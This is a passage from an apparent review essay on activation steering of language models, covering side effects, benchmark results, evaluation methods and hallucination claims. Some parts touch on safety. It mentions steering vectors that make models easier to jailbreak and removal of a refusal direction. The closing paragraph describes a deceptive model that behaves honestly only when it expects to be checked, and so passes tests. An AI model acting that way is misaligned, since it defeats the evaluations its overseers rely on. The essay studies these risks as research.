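| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% | 6.43 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% | 5.17 | 74% |

At strength 0.5, training recovered most of the lost quality, although this attack worked slightly more often on the trained model than on the original. At 0.75, the attack worked equally often on both, and the trained model scored half a point higher, still far below its starting score. This requires a round of fine-tuning, which steering is supposed to avoid. But the trained model also performed better with a different vector, which steers against agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests, so developers may not need to repeat the training for every concept.

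Other methods keep the activation at its original length. One way is to rescale it after adding the vector:

$$a'' = a'\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|a'\|}$$

Rescaling can itself add a little spillover. In the two-number model, steering moved (1,4) to (3,4), and rescaling turns that into about (2.5, 3.3). This restores the original length, but it also shrinks the second number, which is unrelated to honesty, from 4 to 3.3.

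If two vectors overlap, the researcher can subtract from one its component along the other. The vector keeps 98% of its length if their cosine similarity is 0.2, but only 44% if it is 0.9, and what remains may then no longer represent the concept. Wehner and colleagues cite work in which separating vectors this way, together with steering only some tokens, improved control of several concepts. However, the results on cosine similarity suggest that making vectors orthogonal at one layer doesn't guarantee they stay independent in later layers.

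Training a correction against the side effect looks more promising. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does this for vectors that make a model easier to jailbreak. In three models, attacks succeeded no more often with the corrected vectors than without steering, and the correction worked better than simply removing the refusal direction. Scores on four capability tests mostly stayed within a few points of those with the original vectors.

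Yang and colleagues included a length-preserving method and methods that vary the strength in their comparison. No steering method had a stronger intended effect than a written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. These are their results for English prompts on the smaller Gemma model, with each quality scored from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
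|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The difference-in-means vector had the same intended effect on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled.

Researchers can also steer a model during training instead of during use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes doing this with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits, extracted automatically from a written description of the trait. Suppose some fine-tuning data would lower the honesty number in the two-number model by 2. If the researcher subtracts 2 from that number during training, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce the shift, and the model is as honest as before once the vector is removed. The finished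 model runs without steering, so steering doesn't push its activations out of their usual region. But the vector may also have side effects during training. If the weights change to compensate for those, that change will remain after the vector is removed.

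## How can anyone tell whether steering has worked?

The last problem Bartoszcze names is evaluation, and published research supports his concern. Wehner and his co-authors reviewed more than 130 papers for *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Only 35% reported how steering changed a model's general capabilities. Most tested their vectors on data much like the training data, which makes the results too optimistic. Many compared a new method only with early ones that other researchers had already improved on. Most experiments used models with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

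Researchers also seldom publish failures. For the seven most often steered concepts, such as truthfulness and toxicity, Wehner and colleagues counted 83 successful experiments and 2 failures, where success means a significant improvement over the unsteered model. That success rate is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' finding that many behaviours hardly respond to steering.

The survey also compares representation engineering with the alternatives, one paper at a time. The last row covers decoding methods, which adjust the next-token probabilities after the model has computed them.

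| Compared with | Control: better / equal / worse | Keeping capabilities: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

The control results add up to 25 papers for prompting and 26 for fine-tuning, while the text gives 24 and 25. The revised version still has this mismatch, but it is too small to matter. Wehner and colleagues warn of a bigger problem, which is that most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a steering method. The researchers probably spent longer tuning their method than writing the prompt it had to beat. The result also depends on which methods count as steering and which as fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues count ReFT, which trains a small change to the activations, as steering, although they describe it as close to fine-tuning.

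### One test for every method

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, put the methods through a common test, using 500 concepts for each layer they steered in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from labels for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, and each feature's direction can serve as a steering vector. The test of a concept goes like this:

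1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that contain the concept, and the Gemma model writes 72 ordinary ones.
2. Methods that need training learn from these examples. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept.
3. The Gemma model answers 10 everyday requests at 14 steering strengths. Five requests serve to choose the strength and the other five count toward the score.
4. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), for relevance to the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$).

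The score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

If any of the three is zero, the answer scores zero. Otherwise it scores at least 1, so the average score limits how many answers can have succeeded. Across both models and two layers in each, prompting averaged 0.894, difference in means 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. This means that at most 24% of the difference-in-means answers scored above zero on all three, compared with at least 44% of the prompted ones.

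Fine-tuning also beat nearly all the steering methods, but the best "fine-tuning" result, 0.741, came from LoReFT, a form of ReFT, which Wehner's definition counts as representation engineering. By that definition, representation engineering beat fine-tuning on AxBench but lost to prompting.

Newer methods have done much better. These are scores at layer 20, most of them collected by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. (The RePS score given earlier for the smaller model was for a different layer.)

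| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, the AxBench team's own method | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. A-PSR, which is Heyman and Vandeputte's method, learns by imitating prompts. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a written instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. A-PSR therefore computes a strength for each token from that token's own activation:

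$$a' = a + \alpha\,\lambda(a)\,v, \qquad \lambda(a) = \max(0,\; w \cdot a + b)$$

Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ at every layer until the steered activations resemble those the prompt would have produced.

So prompting no longer beats every steering method on AxBench. A-PSR beat it by expressing the concept more, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. Its advantage also disappeared once Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of side effects. They also tested each method in four other languages. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its improvement in English, A-PSR kept 92% and difference in means kept 46%.

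A low score on AxBench can also reflect a bad label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the sparse autoencoder scores by selecting features for their effect on the model's output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these features performed about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, for several subjects. Prompting improved with the simpler labels too, and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge had given some answers a zero for the concept even though they were on or close to the right topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini was biased towards one steering method over another.

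A bigger limitation for safety is that most of the concepts in AxBench are narrow topics, and a model that can be steered to mention baseball in any answer may still be hard to make honest. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three personality traits, which were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text, then compared how strongly each showed the trait. On three models, A-PSR scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100, prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6, and difference in means scored only 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8. These results are good evidence that steering can match prompting on broad behaviours. But the test only measured how well each method brought out bad traits, and it is probably harder to stop a model from making things up than to get it to do so.

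### Four requirements for a good test

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out four requirements. A test should:

- use open-ended answers
- take account of the probabilities behind the text
- allow comparison between behaviours
- compare the result with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model

They show why the first matters with a Llama 2 model steered to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it. When the model was given two options and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone, it picked yes. Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

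An experiment by Pres and colleagues shows why the second requirement matters. They steered the model toward short-sightedness and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the word that decided the answer, the model gave "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 39%, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the model's ten most likely words.

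Their own test measures how steering changes the probability of prepared answers, some showing the behaviour and some its opposite. It concentrates on the answers where the unsteered model's preference is weakest or wrong. The short-sightedness vector made far-sighted answers less likely, as intended, but also made short-sighted answers less likely. Measuring only the far-sighted answers would have made the steering look successful. The test only approximates the first requirement, because GPT-4 wrote all the answers and the steered model writes nothing.

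None of the later tests clearly meets all four. AxBench and the suite by Yang and colleagues use open-ended answers and score every concept on the same scale, but they judge the concept from finished text and miss near-ties like the one about the car. Heyman and Vandeputte's personality test comes closer because they drew ten answers to every question. Repeated draws show how much a model's behaviour varies, provided researchers report the spread and not just the average.

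Raj measured both probabilities and open-ended answers, and got different results. He steered with vectors he had chosen for their effect on two-choice questions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score free answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy. The average score was 1.35 with steering away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. For refusal, steering away lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward it also lowered the score, to 2.51.

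Raj's controls deserve copying because they show that his vectors did more than disturb the model. On the two-choice questions, his vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Three kinds of control vectors had almost no effect: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated answers as much as the real ones did.

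Papers also still differ in the data they use to build and test their vectors. *RepBench* (2026) tries to fix this by compiling contrastive examples from several public benchmarks and checking whether what a method learns carries over to other sources. A vector that captures only one dataset's format should fail this check.

### Are steered models "hallucination-free"?

Bartoszcze writes that interventions can make models "hallucination-free". TruthfulQA, the usual evidence for claims about truthfulness, is a poor test of this claim. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA measures factuality rather than hallucination, because a model often fails by repeating a falsehood from its training data rather than making something up. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. When asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama 3.1 models answer that the word comes from Hawaiian, but the reference answer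 is that it does not stand for anything.

A model can also score well on truthfulness by saying very little. *TruthFlow* (2025) notes that "I have no comment" is among the best answers to some TruthfulQA questions. A vector that produced this reply every time would make a model perfectly truthful but useless. Some researchers therefore multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, which would give that model a score of zero. TruthFlow, which computes a separate correction for each question, also improved truthfulness on three other question sets after training on TruthfulQA. These results are encouraging, but they fall far short of a model that never makes things up.

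How well steering works depends on why the model is wrong. *HACK* (2025) separates cases where a model has the knowledge to answer correctly but still gets the answer wrong from cases where it lacks that knowledge. Models hallucinated on 3% to 14% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly every time, sometimes even with a prompt to be truthful. In that setting, steering corrected about 20% of the hallucinations on trivia questions where the model had the knowledge, and about 6% where it lacked it. The difference makes sense, since a direction for truthfulness doesn't supply missing facts, such as an obscure footballer's birthplace. When the model lacks the answer, the most that steering could reliably do is make it respond that it doesn't know.

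Raj's results are more awkward for Bartoszcze. Steering would have looked successful if Raj had tested it only on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where the hallucination vectors moved answers the intended way in 7 of 8 combinations of model and steering direction. But in free answers, the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he steered toward hallucination or away from it.

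Even a perfect score on a test this small would be weak evidence. A model that makes false statements in 3% of outputs, Bartoszcze's lower figure for current models, would get through 24 independent questions without a mistake 48% of the time. A researcher would need about 300 error-free answers in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, which is still a weaker claim than "hallucination-free".

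### Does control need a correct interpretation?

Wehner and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for where or how a language model represents a concept, so researchers have nothing to compare their vector with. Bartoszcze thinks useful abstractions will be enough for language models, just as a mechanic can repair a radiator without knowing about atoms, but without a ground truth nobody can check those abstractions directly.

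There may be no single right vector for a given behavior. The survey cites one study that found 800 vectors at right angles to one another, each of which made a model write code, and another that found 200 independent vectors for treating a request as harmless. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, 800 such vectors would make up about a fifth of the independent directions.

This does not prove that the model stores the idea of code 800 times. If it had only one direction for code, someone could still pick 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all lean slightly toward it. Each could have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035, with the true direction, so a long enough push along any of them would have the same effect. But the push would need to be about 28 times as long as one along the true direction, and a push that long might well make the text incoherent. Successful steering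 alone can't show whether the model has several representations of code or the methods are picking up something else.

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raise a deeper worry in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), the source of the phrase on Wehner's list of challenges. They argue that activations contain patterns from the text a model reads as well as the patterns it uses to produce its output, and that researchers can't tell the two apart by studying activations alone. Suppose the second number in the two-number model tracks answer length, and the honest examples happen to be longer. If the honest examples average (2,10) and the dishonest ones (1,0), the steering vector is (1,10). If only the first number affects whether later layers produce an honest answer, this vector detects honesty very well in similar examples, but steering with it mostly changes the length.

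Something like this may be happening in real models. AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept, measured as the probability that the method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it. Linear probes scored 0.940, slightly better than asking a language model (0.929). When the same probes were used as steering vectors, they scored 0.098 out of 2. Wu and colleagues conclude that better detection does not directly lead to better steering.

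A defender of steering can reply that control doesn't need a correct interpretation. If pushing along a direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, the model must respond to that direction somehow, even if researchers have mislabelled it. Heyman and Vandeputte's results support this. They trained one version of their method to copy a prompt's effect on the activations and another simply to make the desired answers more likely. On tests of following format instructions, the second version usually did better, even though nothing in its training required it to resemble the model's own way of following them. When they steered one layer of a small Phi-3 model, it followed 63% of the instructions with the second version and 29% with the first.

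I find this reply convincing for ordinary uses.

A company that wants a more cheerful assistant can test the steered assistant on thousands of typical requests. The company doesn't need to know whether its steering vector represents cheerfulness or exclamation marks, as long as customers get what they want and the tests cover the ways customers use the assistant.

The reply is weaker where tests can't cover the cases that matter, and deception is the clearest example. Researchers often compute a vector for honesty by telling a model to be honest in half of the examples and dishonest in the other half. Wehner and colleagues warn that in a model that is trying to deceive people, the instruction to be honest might activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest" instead of "I will be honest". Adding the resulting vector could make the model behave well whenever it expects someone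 to check. It would then pass the same tests as a model that had become honest.
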